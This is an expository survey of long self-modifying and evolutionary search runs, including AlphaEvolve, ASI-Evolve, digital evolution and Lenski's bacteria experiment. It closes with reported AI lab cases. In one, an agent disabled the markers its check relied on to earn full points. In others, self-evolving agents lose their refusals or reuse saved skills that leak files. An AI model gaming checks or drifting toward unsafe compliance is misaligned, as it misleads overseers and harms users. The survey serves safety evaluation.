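Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe DeepMind's more general successor. FunSearch evolved one function of 10 to 20 lines and used millions of samples from small models. AlphaEvolve can evolve hundreds of lines, and with stronger models it needs only thousands of samples, though the paper gives no exact count for any single result. In each round:

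1. Software picks a program from the store, along with a few others as inspiration.
2. It builds a prompt from these programs, their scores and some instructions.
3. One of two Gemini models writes a set of edits.
4. The evaluator runs the edited program, on easy tests first and then on harder ones.
5. The store saves the program with its score.

AlphaEvolve's program store uses two ideas from older evolutionary methods to keep one early success from crowding out everything else. It maintains separate populations that develop mostly on their own, and it reserves a place for the best program of each type. The model can also suggest instructions for its own prompts, which AlphaEvolve evolves in a second store, so the system doing the search also changes a little.

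### A method with 48 multiplications

The standard way to multiply two 4 by 4 matrices takes 64 multiplications of numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2 by 2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8, and applying his method twice reduces the 4 by 4 case to $7 \times 7 = 49$. AlphaEvolve found a method for 4 by 4 matrices of complex numbers that needs 48.

The method also works when the entries are blocks of a larger matrix, so the reduction compounds. Multiplying two matrices of size 1,024 with five levels of splitting takes $(48/49)^5$, or about 90 percent, of the multiplications that Strassen's method would need. Other methods with fewer than 49 multiplications already existed, but Novikov and colleagues explain that those do not work on blocks. An earlier DeepMind system had also reached 47, but only for arithmetic with just the numbers 0 and 1.

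Davis (2025), in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, doubted that AlphaEvolve's 48-multiplication method had much practical value. Multiplying two complex numbers takes three ordinary multiplications, so for matrices of ordinary numbers the method could take anywhere from 50 to 144. Soon afterwards, the mathematicians Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic overcame this objection by transforming the method into one that needs no complex numbers and still takes 48 multiplications.

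AlphaEvolve started with a standard program that searches for such methods by gradual adjustment, and evolved it into a better search program, which then found the method. AlphaEvolve's edits added random noise, a penalty that pushes values toward whole and half numbers, and a different update rule. The benefit came from combining these techniques, each of which is fairly familiar.

The improved program came from 15 successive mutations. A search can therefore sample thousands of edits while only a short chain of them leads to the result. Such a search provides less evidence than its number of samples suggests about what happens after 5,000 self-modifications that each build on the last.

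AlphaEvolve also tried more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known answer on about 75 percent and beat it on about 20 percent. In 11 dimensions, for example, it fitted 593 equal spheres around a central one, where the record had been 592. Davis points out that DeepMind did not publish the problems on which AlphaEvolve failed to set a record, or how many attempts and how much human effort the successes took.

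### What the search adds to a single prompt

Novikov and colleagues tested whether accumulation mattered by giving the model the same starting program every time, so that no edit could build on an earlier one. With the same computing budget, this version did clearly worse than the full system on both matrix multiplication and sphere packing, averaged over three runs. FunSearch also depended on its store of earlier programs. When its prompts were less varied, none of five runs found a full-sized version of the structure being sought.

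Repeated sampling from the starting program did not catch up with a search that built on earlier revisions, at least within the compute budget DeepMind used. This is close to the equal-compute comparison that the experiments on self-modifying agents lack. It shows improvement in the program being revised, but it doesn't show that the model got better at revising programs. Results on matrix multiplication also got worse when DeepMind turned off the evolution of prompts, which is weak evidence that a small change to the searcher can help.

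People also contribute a great deal. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that a programmer supplies instructions, some initial code and an evaluator for each new use. Writing a good evaluator can be the hard part. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts who used AlphaEvolve, reports that they spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would guide it to valid solutions. Once people have set up the problem, a run may go on for thousands of samples without human help.

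### Faster training for the next model

AlphaEvolve has also improved code that Google uses to train Gemini, the family of models that writes AlphaEvolve's edits. Training relies on a low-level routine, called a kernel, that multiplies large matrices by cutting them into tiles. AlphaEvolve searched for a better rule for choosing the tile size, using half of a collection of real matrix shapes to guide the search and the other half to test the result. The new rule made the kernel 23 percent faster on average than the experts' rule and cut Gemini's total training time by 1 percent. The work took days instead of several months.

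The search does speed up the training of the language model that runs it, but only slightly. A kernel that runs 1.23 times as fast takes about 19 percent less time, so a 1 percent overall saving means the kernel accounted for only about 5 percent of training time. Even an infinitely fast kernel would save only that 5 percent, and further progress would have to come from other parts of the code.

The new rule also leaves the kernel's mathematics unchanged. It makes Gemini's training slightly faster without changing what the model learns, so any new ability would have to come from how Google uses the time saved.

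### A run of 1,773 rounds

Xu, Mi and colleagues (2026) report a run of well over 1,000 rounds in *ASI-Evolve*. Their system designs attention layers, the parts of a language model that relate each word to earlier ones. The standard design needs a great deal of computation on long texts, so researchers have invented more efficient ones, and the run started from one of these, DeltaNet. ASI-Evolve began with about 150 notes from 100 research papers. After each experiment, a component called the analyzer recorded what the results suggested, and the system could look up these lessons in later rounds.

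Over 1,773 rounds the system produced 1,350 candidates, and 105 of them beat DeltaNet in medium-sized models. Xu and colleagues then trained five of these in larger models with 1.3 billion weights.

| Architecture | Tests that guided the search | Held-out tests | All tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet, the starting point | 55.76 | 44.74 | 51.04 |
| Mamba2, designed by people | 56.47 | 44.61 | 51.38 |
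| FusionGatedFIRNet | 57.28 | 44.99 | 52.01 |
| HierGateNet | 56.59 | 45.40 | 51.79 |
| ContentSharpRouter | 56.44 | 45.19 | 51.61 |
| PathGateFusionNet | 56.62 | 44.63 | 51.48 |
| AdaMultiPathGateNet | 55.74 | 44.93 | 51.11 |

The paper's headline result is that its best design beat DeltaNet by 0.97 points, nearly three times Mamba2's gain of 0.34. Most of that gain comes from the tests that guided the search, where the design gained 1.52 points, compared with 0.25 on the held-out tests. Averaged over all five designs, the gains were 0.77 points on the tests that guided the search and 0.29 on the held-out tests. The designs are probably a little better than DeltaNet, but this is ordinary progress on a well-studied component.

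Xu and colleagues also traced where the designs came from. About 52 percent drew on the research papers and 38 percent on the system's own experience. The other 10 percent drew on neither, and they counted these as novel. Among the 105 best designs, the share from experience rose to 45 percent and the novel share fell to under 7 percent, or about seven designs. So the system learned from its own results, but its novel ideas succeeded less often than the rest.

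The second half of the run mostly refined designs from the first. Of the strong designs from that half, 78 percent improved on designs from before round 900. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the scoring formula, which they had built to explore early and refine later. The run is therefore weak evidence that long searches generally run out of new ideas, but there was also no sign of a qualitative change late in the search.

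In one of its shorter searches on other problems, the same system designed rules for cleaning training data. A model trained on the cleaned text averaged 44.1 percent on 18 tests, up from 40.2, and its score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, rose from 27.5 to 46.1 percent. Four multiple-choice tests accounted for nearly 90 percent of the total gain, and the original model had scored close to random guessing on all four. On TriviaQA, which asks for facts without offering options, the gain was only 1.3 points. The cleaned data may have taught the model how to answer multiple-choice questions more than it taught new facts.

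Xu and colleagues tested what the research notes and the analyzer contribute on a smaller task, packing 26 circles into a square to maximize the sum of their radii. Without the notes, the system started slowly, then its score jumped once it had gathered enough experience. Without the analyzer, it started well but then stopped improving for a long time. The full system reached 2.636 in 17 rounds. AlphaEvolve and two other systems also ended at about 2.636, probably because of a limit in the problem itself, which may have no better solution.

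### An optimizer evolved "from zero"

A search system can also edit itself while it runs. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (Yu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) presents HADA, a system that designs optimizers, which are programs that look for the lowest point of an unknown function by sampling it. Each optimizer uses a small neural network to adjust its search as it runs. One agent edits the optimizer's code. A second, the hyper agent, rewrites the first agent's instructions and its own, somewhat like AEvo's meta agent, which edits that system's search procedure.

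The starting version was a simple optimizer that already worked, although the title says that the optimizer evolved "from zero". It scored 0.883 on the test functions, where 1 means finding the lowest point every time, and beat seven of the eight published optimizers in the comparison. After 100 rounds, HADA's best version scored 0.967, against 0.894 for the best published optimizer. This is a large improvement, closing about 69 percent of the gap between the best published optimizer and a perfect score. The paper's figure of 121.7 percent is larger because it measures both scores relative to the worst optimizer's score.

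The score rose from 0.877 to 0.920 at round 4, and the next large gain, from 0.918 to 0.971, came only at round 63. The hyper agent eventually wrote in its instructions that more than 30 rounds had gone into adjusting the constants of one known method, with no benefit. At round 63 it told itself to check whether every edit was really new, and told the other agent to combine different optimizers with local search and to give the neural network information about the search's progress.

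The modification policy changed just before a long stall ended, as someone who expects late gains from self-modification would predict. However, all the ingredients were standard methods that the language model very likely knew from training. Yu and colleagues also did not run a version with a frozen hyper agent, so the jump might have come without the policy change.

### New artefacts and new capabilities

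A search can produce a previously unknown result without making the language model that runs it more capable. After FunSearch found its 512-point cap set, its language model had the same weights and would have worked the same way on any other problem as before. Weindel and Heckel (2025), in *LLM-Guided Search for Deletion-Correcting Codes*, had to run a new search when they applied FunSearch to codes for messages that lose symbols in transit.

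The artefacts themselves differ in how far they reach:

| Artefact | Where it works |
|---|---|
| Cap set of 512 points | Eight dimensions only |
| Arrangement of 593 spheres | Eleven dimensions only |
| 48-multiplication method | Any 4 by 4 matrices, and larger ones in blocks |
| Rule for tile sizes | New matrix shapes in the same kernel |
| ASI-Evolve's attention layers | Larger models, with small gains on held-out tests |
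| HADA's optimizer | Other test functions and drone routes, without retraining |

Some of these artefacts transfer well, but a method that multiplies all 4 by 4 matrices does not help AlphaEvolve write a better proof or find a software flaw. The search method transfers too. For example, ASI-Evolve ran a separate search of over 100 rounds for a model that predicts which drugs bind to which proteins. The resulting model scored 86.1 on drugs absent from the training data, compared with 79.2 for the starting model. People again supplied the goal, the starting model and notes from about 80 papers. New Atlas' *Self-improving AI model has people talking* quotes Xu Weixian, one of the researchers, as saying that the initial purpose and core ideas always come from humans.

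The better candidates for a new capability of the searcher are the things it keeps for its own use, such as AlphaEvolve's evolved prompts, ASI-Evolve's lessons and the hyper agent's instructions. Researchers could test these by giving them to a fresh run on an unrelated problem and comparing it with a run that starts without them, as the *Hyperagents* experiments did with their meta agents. Yu and colleagues did part of this test when they started HADA on two further kinds of optimization problem from the optimizer it had already evolved. It beat specialized methods there, but they compared it with published optimizers rather than with a fresh run from the simple template, so the results don't show how much the earlier work helped.

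An artefact can also become a capability if the system keeps it as a tool. An agent that stored HADA's optimizer and called it for optimization tasks could do things it could not do before, much like Fable 5 with its chess engine. Most of the program searches described here end before that step, and the finished program goes to people.

It is only partly reassuring for safety if the language model becomes no more capable during a long search. If the evaluator rewarded breaking into a server, the search might still find a working attack. Asking the model a few direct questions beforehand would not reveal this risk, because AlphaEvolve's results show that a model with a store of earlier programs and a reliable scorer can find programs that repeated sampling from the same starting point does not.

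## Long evolutionary runs in computers and in bacteria

The program that found AlphaEvolve's 48-multiplication method came from 15 successive edits. Biologists have recorded much longer chains of inherited changes in bacteria and in small programs that copy themselves. They kept many of the intermediate versions, so they could later check which changes mattered.

### Programs that copy themselves

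In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) used Avida, a software platform in which short programs copy themselves, mutate and compete. Each program, or digital organism, is a loop of instructions from a set of 26. Copying is imperfect, so a new program may have an instruction changed, missing or added. Each new program replaces an existing one on a grid that holds 3,600, so programs that copy themselves faster leave more descendants.

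Programs read strings of 32 bits, and a program that output the correct result of any of nine logic functions got more processing time, so it ran faster. The hardest function was EQU ("equals"), which compares two strings and writes a 1 wherever their bits match. The only logic instruction was NAND, which gives 0 if both inputs are 1 and otherwise gives 1. Performing a function that needs at least $n$ NAND operations multiplied a program's speed by $2^n$, from 2 for the simplest functions to 32 for EQU. These rewards multiplied together, so a program that performed all nine functions ran $2^{25}$, or about 34 million, times as fast as one that performed none.

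The ancestor had 50 instructions, of which 15 did the copying and 35 did nothing. It could perform none of the nine functions, and no single mutation could give it even the easiest. Lenski and colleagues ran 50 populations, each for as long as the ancestor would take to go through nearly 16,000 generations, and 23 of the populations evolved EQU.

The researchers examined one of the 23 in detail. In the line of descent that led to its first EQU program, a program differed from its parent at 111 steps. Of these, 45 made the program reproduce faster, 48 made no difference and 18 were harmful. The last step changed a single instruction, but when the researchers disabled each of the program's 60 instructions in turn, they found that EQU needed 35 of them. Of those 35, 27 had appeared since the ancestor, 26 of them before any program in the line could perform EQU. This result passes the test of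 dependence on a chain of changes more clearly than any result from self-modifying agents so far.

In the first program to perform EQU, the change just before EQU appeared had cut fitness by more than half, because it destroyed the simpler NAND function. Only two programs ever had this damaged version. When Lenski and colleagues reversed that change in the EQU program, EQU disappeared. A plain hill climber would have discarded the damaged version and missed the step to EQU. In 3 of the 23 populations, EQU depended on a harmful change immediately before it.

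### What happened without partial rewards

Lenski and colleagues then changed which functions earned a reward.

| Functions that earned a reward | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|
| All nine | 23 of 50 (46%) |
| All but one or two of the simpler ones | 124 of 360 (34%) |
| EQU only | 0 of 50 |

The middle row combines 36 versions of the experiment, each of which removed the reward for one simpler function or one pair of them. EQU evolved at least once in every version, so no particular stepping stone was necessary. But EQU never evolved without any rewards for simpler functions, even though those populations tried more programs, 21.5 million on average against 12.2 million. With zero successes in 50 runs, the true success rate could still be as high as about 6 percent.

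This is an experimental counterpart to the earlier calculation about an ability that requires five changes. It also resembles *DELTA-Code*, where a language model learned nothing from hard programming problems until it got partial credit. Lenski and colleagues expected some readers to complain that they had "stacked the deck" by rewarding the simpler functions. They reply that evolutionary theory requires useful intermediate stages, which is a fair answer for biology. But the tests in a self-modification run may not reward the parts of an ability before the whole works.

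EQU is also not an emergent capability in the sense used here, because the researchers rewarded it. Once a population could perform all nine functions, the only improvement left was faster copying.

### Citrate use after 31,000 generations

Bacteria in a long-running experiment evolved the ability to feed on citrate, which nobody had set as a goal. The biologist Richard Lenski started the experiment in 1988 with twelve populations of *E. coli* from the same ancestral strain. His laboratory moves 1 percent of each culture into fresh liquid every day and freezes samples every 500 generations. The liquid contains a little glucose, which the bacteria eat, and about twelve times as many molecules of citrate, which *E. coli* normally cannot use when oxygen is present. The citrate comes from a 1950 recipe that later laboratories never adjusted.

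*Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation* (Blount, Borland and Lenski, 2008) reported that one of the twelve populations evolved the ability to feed on citrate after about 31,500 generations. Biologists divide this process into three stages, which *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018) describes in detail.

The first stage is potentiation, in which earlier mutations make the ability easier to reach without producing it. The second is actualization, when the ability first appears. The ancestor already had a gene, *citT*, for a protein that brings citrate into the cell, but it used this gene only without oxygen. A mutation placed a copy of the gene beside a genetic switch that stays on when oxygen is present, which let the cells use a small part of the citrate. The last stage is refinement. To import citrate, the cell has to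 export other useful compounds, such as succinate. A further mutation turned on a second protein that brings these compounds back in, and by 33,000 generations the cells could use all the citrate they got each day.

### Replays from the freezer

The wait may have been long because the necessary mutation was very rare and could have come at any time, or because earlier mutations had to make it more likely first. Blount and colleagues tested these explanations by thawing samples from different points in the population's history and letting them evolve again.

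None of 8.4 trillion ancestral cells evolved the ability to use citrate, nor did any of 9 trillion cells descended from samples of the first 15,000 generations. Some later samples did produce citrate users, though rarely. If the chance had been the same throughout, early and late samples should have produced them about equally often. Blount and colleagues concluded that at least one mutation that made citrate use more likely to evolve had arisen by 20,000 generations.

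Leon and colleagues later measured the potential more directly. They inserted a switched-on copy of *citT* into the ancestor and into 24 evolved strains that could not use citrate, then had each altered strain compete with an unaltered version of itself. Along the line that eventually evolved citrate use, the effect changed direction twice:

| Strains tested | Effect of the first citrate mutation on fitness |
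|---|---|
| Ancestor and early strains | +1.7% |
| About 10,000 to 20,000 generations | −5.4% |
| 25,000 to 27,000 generations | +0.4%, too small to tell from zero |
| From 29,000 generations | +2.4% |

So the mutation was probably slightly useful from the start of the experiment. Leon and colleagues argue that it failed to spread then because the population was also producing mutations that made much better use of glucose. Suppose a citrate mutant has a 1 percent advantage and a glucose mutant 10 percent. While the ancestor doubles 100 times, the citrate mutant doubles 101 times and the glucose mutant 110 times, so the ratio of glucose mutants to citrate mutants grows by a factor of $2^9$, or about 500. Later, other mutations made switching on *citT* harmful, and then further mutations removed the harm. By 29,000 generations, the gains from using glucose better had become small, and a 2.4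 percent advantage was among the best still available.

The claim about competition comes from models of how fast the population was adapting, since nobody observed the rival mutations directly. The measured benefits at the start and the end are too close to distinguish with confidence. But the harmful period in the middle is clear, and the slowing of progress on glucose is well established.

If the explanation is right, the slowdown on the main task helped the new ability survive. A stopping rule for self-modification based only on the rate of improvement would tend to end a run during such a slowdown. A system that mostly branches from its highest-scoring versions might also pass over one with a weak new ability while bigger gains are available elsewhere.

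EQU and citrate use depend on history in different ways. In Avida, the earlier changes became working parts of EQU. In the bacteria, the two main mutations are enough for full citrate use, according to *Fine-tuning citrate synthase flux potentiates and refines metabolic innovation* (2015), in which researchers rebuilt strains with only those two. The earlier mutations mattered because they affected whether the first step would survive.

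This shows a limit of the fourth test for an emergent capability, which removes early changes from the final version or adds the last change to the starting version. The test would correctly show that citrate use needs very few changes. It would not show that those changes were very unlikely to arise for most of the run, which a replay can show.

### The same ability within weeks

Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich (2016), in *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli by Direct Selection*, objected that citrate use was never very hard to evolve. They kept *E. coli* for weeks in liquids where citrate was the only food or nearly so, and obtained 46 independent citrate users. Weak citrate use appeared in as few as 12 generations, and full use in fewer than 100. The mutations affected the same two transport genes as in Lenski's experiment. The researchers concluded that the experimental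 conditions had caused the 15-year delay, and that the bacteria had evolved no new genetic information because they only switched on genes they already had.

Roth and Maisnier-Patin (2016), in *Reinterpreting Long-Term Evolution Experiments*, raised the similar possibility that the delay came from intermittent selection. In Lenski's experiment, citrate gives cells an advantage mainly in the hours after the glucose runs out and before the next transfer.

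Blount and Lenski accepted the data but not the interpretation. *An Intelligent Design Creationist disputes the evolution of citrate utilization* (2016), a partisan blog post, quotes their reply at length. They point out that they had also obtained citrate users within weeks from suitable strains on citrate-only plates. The trait's fast evolution under those conditions doesn't make it any less rare under the original ones. They compare the argument about information to a claim that a new book contains nothing new because its letters and words appear in other books.

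Leon and colleagues' findings mostly reconcile the two sides. If a cell can't grow at all without the mutation, the mutation helps whatever other mutations the cell has, and no glucose mutation can outcompete it. Earlier history hardly matters in that case, though it mattered a great deal under Lenski's conditions.

When Van Hofwegen and colleagues used Lenski's own ancestral strain, direct selection produced only weak citrate users, which also limits their claim. They attribute the weak citrate use to a defect in the strain that keeps the second transport gene switched off.

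They also estimate that the two necessary mutations would occur together in about one cell in $10^{14}$, and Lenski's experiment had gone through roughly $10^{14}$ cells. The wait would then be about as long as expected without any potentiation, but the estimate doesn't explain why later samples did better in the replays.

Minnich and Hovde (2025) note in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype* that no more citrate users have arisen in the experiment in the 20 years since. This is weak evidence for either side, because citrate use arose only once in 15 years across twelve populations, or once in 180 population-years. If that rate stayed constant, the other eleven populations would have about a 29 percent chance of producing none in another 20 years.

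For self-modification, this dispute is mainly about elicitation. The ancestor had the citrate transporter but didn't use it when oxygen was present, much as a language model may have a skill that its scaffold doesn't bring out. Direct selection produced citrate use within weeks, compared with 15 years in the undirected run. Before a long self-modification run, an evaluator could similarly train copies of the starting system toward a dangerous ability and see how quickly it appears. Quick success would suggest that the long run might produce the ability without being directed toward it. Failure would be less informative, as the weak results from Lenski's strain suggest.

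### Replicators from random code

Avida's ancestor could copy itself because people programmed it to. In *Computational Life* (2024), Blaise Agüera y Arcas and colleagues at Google asked whether self-copying would arise without such an ancestor. They filled a "soup" with 131,072 programs, each a string of 64 random bytes. In their main experiments, the programming language was a variant of Brainfuck, a minimal language with a handful of one-character instructions. The computer repeatedly joined two programs end to end, ran the combined string, and split it again. A running program could overwrite any byte in the combined string, so programs could change themselves and each other. The experiment had no fitness score or other reward.

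Little happened for a long time, and then a program that copied itself over its partner would appear and quickly take over much of the soup. About 40 percent of runs made this change within 16,000 epochs, where an epoch gives each program roughly one interaction. The change also happened without random mutation, so the programs' changes to one another were enough to produce it. The replicators then competed, and more complicated dynamics followed.

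If this change were equally likely in every epoch, it would appear in about one in 400 runs of 80 epochs. An epoch in the soup is nothing like a round in which an agent writes a tool, but the change is still a clear example of a qualitative change that a short run would almost always miss. The example also meets the condition that nobody selected for the ability.

Self-copying was unusually easy to reach, though. The language has instructions that copy a byte from one place to another, so a short loop is enough to make a replicator, and any replicator spreads as soon as it exists. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues found replicators in several other languages, but not in SUBLEQ, which has only one instruction. People have written replicators in SUBLEQ, but they are much longer. Whether a long run produces something new therefore depends heavily on how many steps it takes to get there and on whether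 the earlier steps have any effect.

### Tierra and the stall

An evolutionary run that produces new behaviour early may not keep producing it. In 1991 the ecologist Thomas Ray described Tierra, a world of self-copying programs that later inspired Avida. He wrote an ancestor of 80 instructions and let its descendants compete for memory and processor time. Parasites of 45 instructions soon appeared, which could not copy themselves alone and used their neighbours' copying code. Resistant hosts evolved next, and then programs that exploited the parasites, although Ray had not written any of these strategies.

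Evolution in Tierra then mostly made copying shorter and faster. The programs had little to do besides copy themselves, so evolution had few other ways to improve them. Later artificial worlds have also tended to produce a burst of novelty followed by refinement, and getting past the refinement stage has been a central problem of the field ever since.

### Counting evolutionary activity

To tell whether a system was still producing adaptive novelty, Mark Bedau, Norman Packard and their colleagues developed measures of evolutionary activity in the 1990s. An observer first chooses the components to follow, such as whole programs, genes or species. Each component $i$ has a counter $a_i(t)$, which goes up by one for every time step in which the component exists. The total activity at time $t$ is

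$$A(t)=\sum_i a_i(t),$$

summed over the components present at that time.

A component may persist by luck, so researchers compare the run with a shadow version that has the same numbers of births, deaths and mutations, but in which individuals reproduce and die at random. If components in the shadow hardly ever reach a count of, say, 500, one that passes 500 in the real run has probably survived because it is useful. A system counts as unbounded if components keep passing the threshold and total activity keeps growing. In 1997, Bedau and colleagues applied these measures to two artificial worlds and to the fossil record, and found that activity kept growing only in the fossil record.

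The measures have serious weaknesses. Their results depend on what the observer chooses to follow and hold only for the length of the run, as with Hughes and colleagues' definition of open-endedness. The measures also don't distinguish important from trivial novelty. If a system were rewarded for the length of a list, it would keep adding entries, and each entry would persist because it increased the reward. The measures would then count this as unbounded evolution, even though the list had only grown longer.

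In 2001 Alastair Channon reported that Geb, his world of simulated agents with evolving neural networks, passed the test for unbounded activity. The result was important for the field, but passing the test doesn't identify any ability the agents gained.

Researchers could adapt the measure to self-modifying agents by tracking their tools and notes. They would need to count how often an agent uses a tool rather than how long the file exists. In Singh and colleagues' chess runs, one model hardly ever used its saved tools, yet the files persisted. Even an accurate count would show only that the agent kept finding new things worth keeping, so evaluators would still have to test what it could do with them.

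### Bacteria compared with coding agents

Mutations are blind, whereas a language model can read a failure log, work out what is missing and write several coordinated parts in one edit. Lenski and colleagues wrote a 19-instruction program for EQU by hand, while evolution took between 51 and 721 steps to reach the function. So the lack of intermediate rewards should be a smaller obstacle for a coding agent, at least if the ability resembles software that people have already written. But blind mutation has the advantage of no bias against edits that look strange.

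Evolution makes undirected changes, but it compensates by trying many of them. An average Avida population with all rewards tried 12.2 million different programs, about 150,000 times as many as the 80 agents in a Darwin Gödel Machine run. Testing 12.2 million agents at \$350 each would cost about \$4.3 billion. Large populations also keep neutral and slightly harmful versions for a while without a separate archive. Most agent systems need an archive to do this, and one with a few dozen versions covers far fewer possibilities.

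Organisms also change their environment, so one new ability can create openings for others, whereas a benchmark of programming problems stays the same however good the agent becomes. Turner, Blount and colleagues (2023), in *Evolution of a cross-feeding interaction following a key innovation*, found that citrate use turned an environment with one food source into one with at least five. The citrate users released other compounds, and the cells that still could not use citrate evolved to eat them.

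Even without such openings, improvement can continue for a long time. *Microbial Experimental Evolution* (2019) reports that Lenski's populations were still adapting after 61,500 generations, though biologists might once have expected them to reach their best possible fitness within a few thousand. Nearly all of that adaptation improved what the bacteria could already do, and only one of the twelve populations gained the ability to use citrate.

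Because of these differences, we can't convert generations into rounds, or use the appearance of citrate use at generation 31,500 to predict whether an agent would gain a new ability at round 500, at round 50,000 or never. The lesson about history carries over better, because it requires only that changes persist and affect what later changes can do, and both are true of self-modifying agents. Two versions of an agent with the same score and the same abilities in every test may therefore differ greatly in what they could become after a few more changes.

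### How to replay a self-modification run

Software is easier to replay than bacteria, since a saved version is an exact copy and researchers can start as many runs from it as their budget allows. Suppose an agent gains a surprising ability at round 180. Researchers could return to the versions from round 0 and round 150, start 20 new runs from each, and give every run the same number of rounds and budget. If the ability appeared about equally often from both, it was probably a rare find that didn't depend on the changes made before round 150. If it appeared mostly in the runs from round 150, those changes had made it more likely.

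The comparison needs enough replays to distinguish a real difference from chance. If five of 20 replays from the later version succeeded and none of 20 from the earlier one did, a one-sided Fisher's exact test would give a 2.4 percent probability of such a split by chance alone. With three successes instead of five, the probability would be 11.5 percent. One Darwin Gödel Machine run cost \$22,000, so 40 replays of the same length would cost \$880,000. Shorter replays would cost less but would miss abilities that take longer to develop.

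*Hyperagents* compared inherited agents with a fresh start, which was close to a replay, but it measured the average score on a known task and did not test for a rare new ability.

Replays can also be useful before anything surprising happens. Researchers could take the versions from rounds 0, 50 and 100 and push copies of each toward a dangerous ability, as Van Hofwegen and colleagues pushed bacteria toward citrate. If the later versions acquired the ability sooner or more often, the run would have increased the risk even though none of the saved versions had it.

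## Case reports and observations from AI laboratories

Researchers can learn from replaying a run only if their tests measure the same thing late in the run as at the start. In one experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent raised its score by breaking the test.

### An agent that disabled its own check

When given a very long log, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a tool command and an invented result instead of running the tool. Zhang and colleagues started a separate run of 150 rounds to fix this in their agents. Software added markers to the log whenever an agent actually used a tool. If the model's own text contained those markers, the model was imitating a tool call, and the agent lost points.

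One agent earned the full 2.0 points after two modifications without solving the problem. Against its instructions, it had stopped writing the markers that the check relied on, so the check found nothing wrong. Another agent earned 1.67 points without gaming the check, after trying fixes such as deleting invented tool results from its output. The agents could not see the checking code while they modified themselves. Zhang and colleagues found that this kind of gaming was more common when agents could see the code.

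The edit moved the log to a neater format, so it may have been a careless clean-up rather than an attempt to cheat. The loop rewards it either way, because selection depends only on the score. The agent needed no new ability, since rewriting a logging routine is ordinary programming. But its score no longer measured what the researchers cared about, and any descendants would have inherited the fault.

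### Self-modification that weakens safety

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, use the word misevolution for self-modification that leads to harm nobody intended. They let agents change one part of themselves at a time. In two of the experiments, they asked for malicious code before and after the changes:

| What the agent changed | Refused, before | Refused, after | Attack worked, before | Attack worked, after |
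|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its memory, over 3 rounds of software repair | 99.4% | 54.4% | 0.6% | 20.6% |
| Its workflow, over 20 rounds of programming exercises | 36.3% | 5.6% | 54.4% | 83.1% |

The rows come from different models, so only the changes within a row are informative. In the first row, the agent's prompt for the harmful requests included strategies it had drawn up from its own repair work. The agent became much less cautious but often failed to do the harm, and about 25 percent of the requests led to neither a refusal nor a working attack.

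In the second row, the new workflow makes three separate attempts and then picks an answer, preferring detailed ones. Probability alone could explain most of the drop in refusals. If each attempt independently ends in a refusal 36.3 percent of the time, all three do so only $0.363^3 \approx 4.8$ percent of the time, close to the 5.6 percent that Shao and colleagues measured. The match may be partly luck, since a model tends to refuse the same requests each time. Still, a workflow that discards refusals can look much more dangerous even though the model inside it has not changed.

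Changes to weights had a similar effect. In one method, a model invents coding tasks, solves them and trains on the results. Shao and colleagues tested two such models every ten steps over 200 training steps and found that their answers to harmful prompts gradually became less safe. Extra safety training then raised one model's share of safe answers from 59.5 to 62.75 percent, still below its level before the self-training. A before-and-after comparison doesn't show whether the self-generated tasks caused the loss or any further training on code would have done the same.

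The evidence on tools is weaker. Agents wrote a tool for a harmless job and then received a similar job containing a security trap, such as an archive that could overwrite system files. They handled the second job unsafely 65.5 percent of the time, averaged over eight models. There is no matching figure for agents that start the second job from scratch, so the stored tool's contribution is unknown.

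In one of these experiments, a simulated customer-service agent kept a memory of its conversations for 100 rounds, and the researchers gave it ten test questions every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 50 but had become much less safe by round 60. Between those rounds, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and concluded that refunds lead to high ratings. A safety test at round 50 would have missed the change. However, this was a single run with a small test, and one chance conversation could have moved the change to almost any round.

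### Harmless experience as a cause

*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) added a better control. The agents stored lessons from harmless tasks only, and the models' weights stayed fixed. The researchers then gave the agents harmful tasks in a web browser. For the control, they replaced the lessons with an equal length of extra general instructions, in case a longer prompt alone made the agents behave unsafely. The table gives the share of harmful tasks on which the agents behaved unsafely.

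| Model | Before | With stored lessons | Longer prompt, no lessons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

The lessons added 12 points on average, and the longer prompt added one to two. In a simulated household, the lessons added 6.5 points, while the longer prompt made no clear difference. This is good evidence that the content of the lessons matters. Zhao and colleagues attribute the effect to the fact that the lessons all describe how to get something done without saying when to stop. Giving the agent more lessons at a time made it less safe, though each lesson was harmless on its own.

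When the memory also held examples of refusals, the agents did less harm but refused more harmless requests. In the household setting, the damage appeared early and then mostly levelled off, and no model recovered. Zhao and colleagues also report runs of more than 800 steps in which safety kept declining. These runs are longer than most published self-modification runs, but each step adds a lesson to a memory rather than redesigning the agent.

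In a later study, *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether a harmful procedure can survive after the original request is gone. They ran agents through 18 tasks, half of them malicious, and let the agents save reusable procedures called skills. Then they wiped everything except the skills and gave the agents three harmless tasks. In a typical case, a user asks for a script that sends private settings files to an outside address and wants it saved as the team's standard. Much later, someone asks only for the standard scripts, and the agent sets up the leak again.

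All 21 combinations of agent and learning method saved unsafe skills, and 15 did more harm in the new session than the same agent without saved skills. On the new tasks, one agent, OpenClaw, retrieved an unsafe skill 35.3 percent of the time and caused harm 21.3 percent of the time. Checking skills both when the agent saved them and when it reused them lowered the rate of harm to 4.0 percent.

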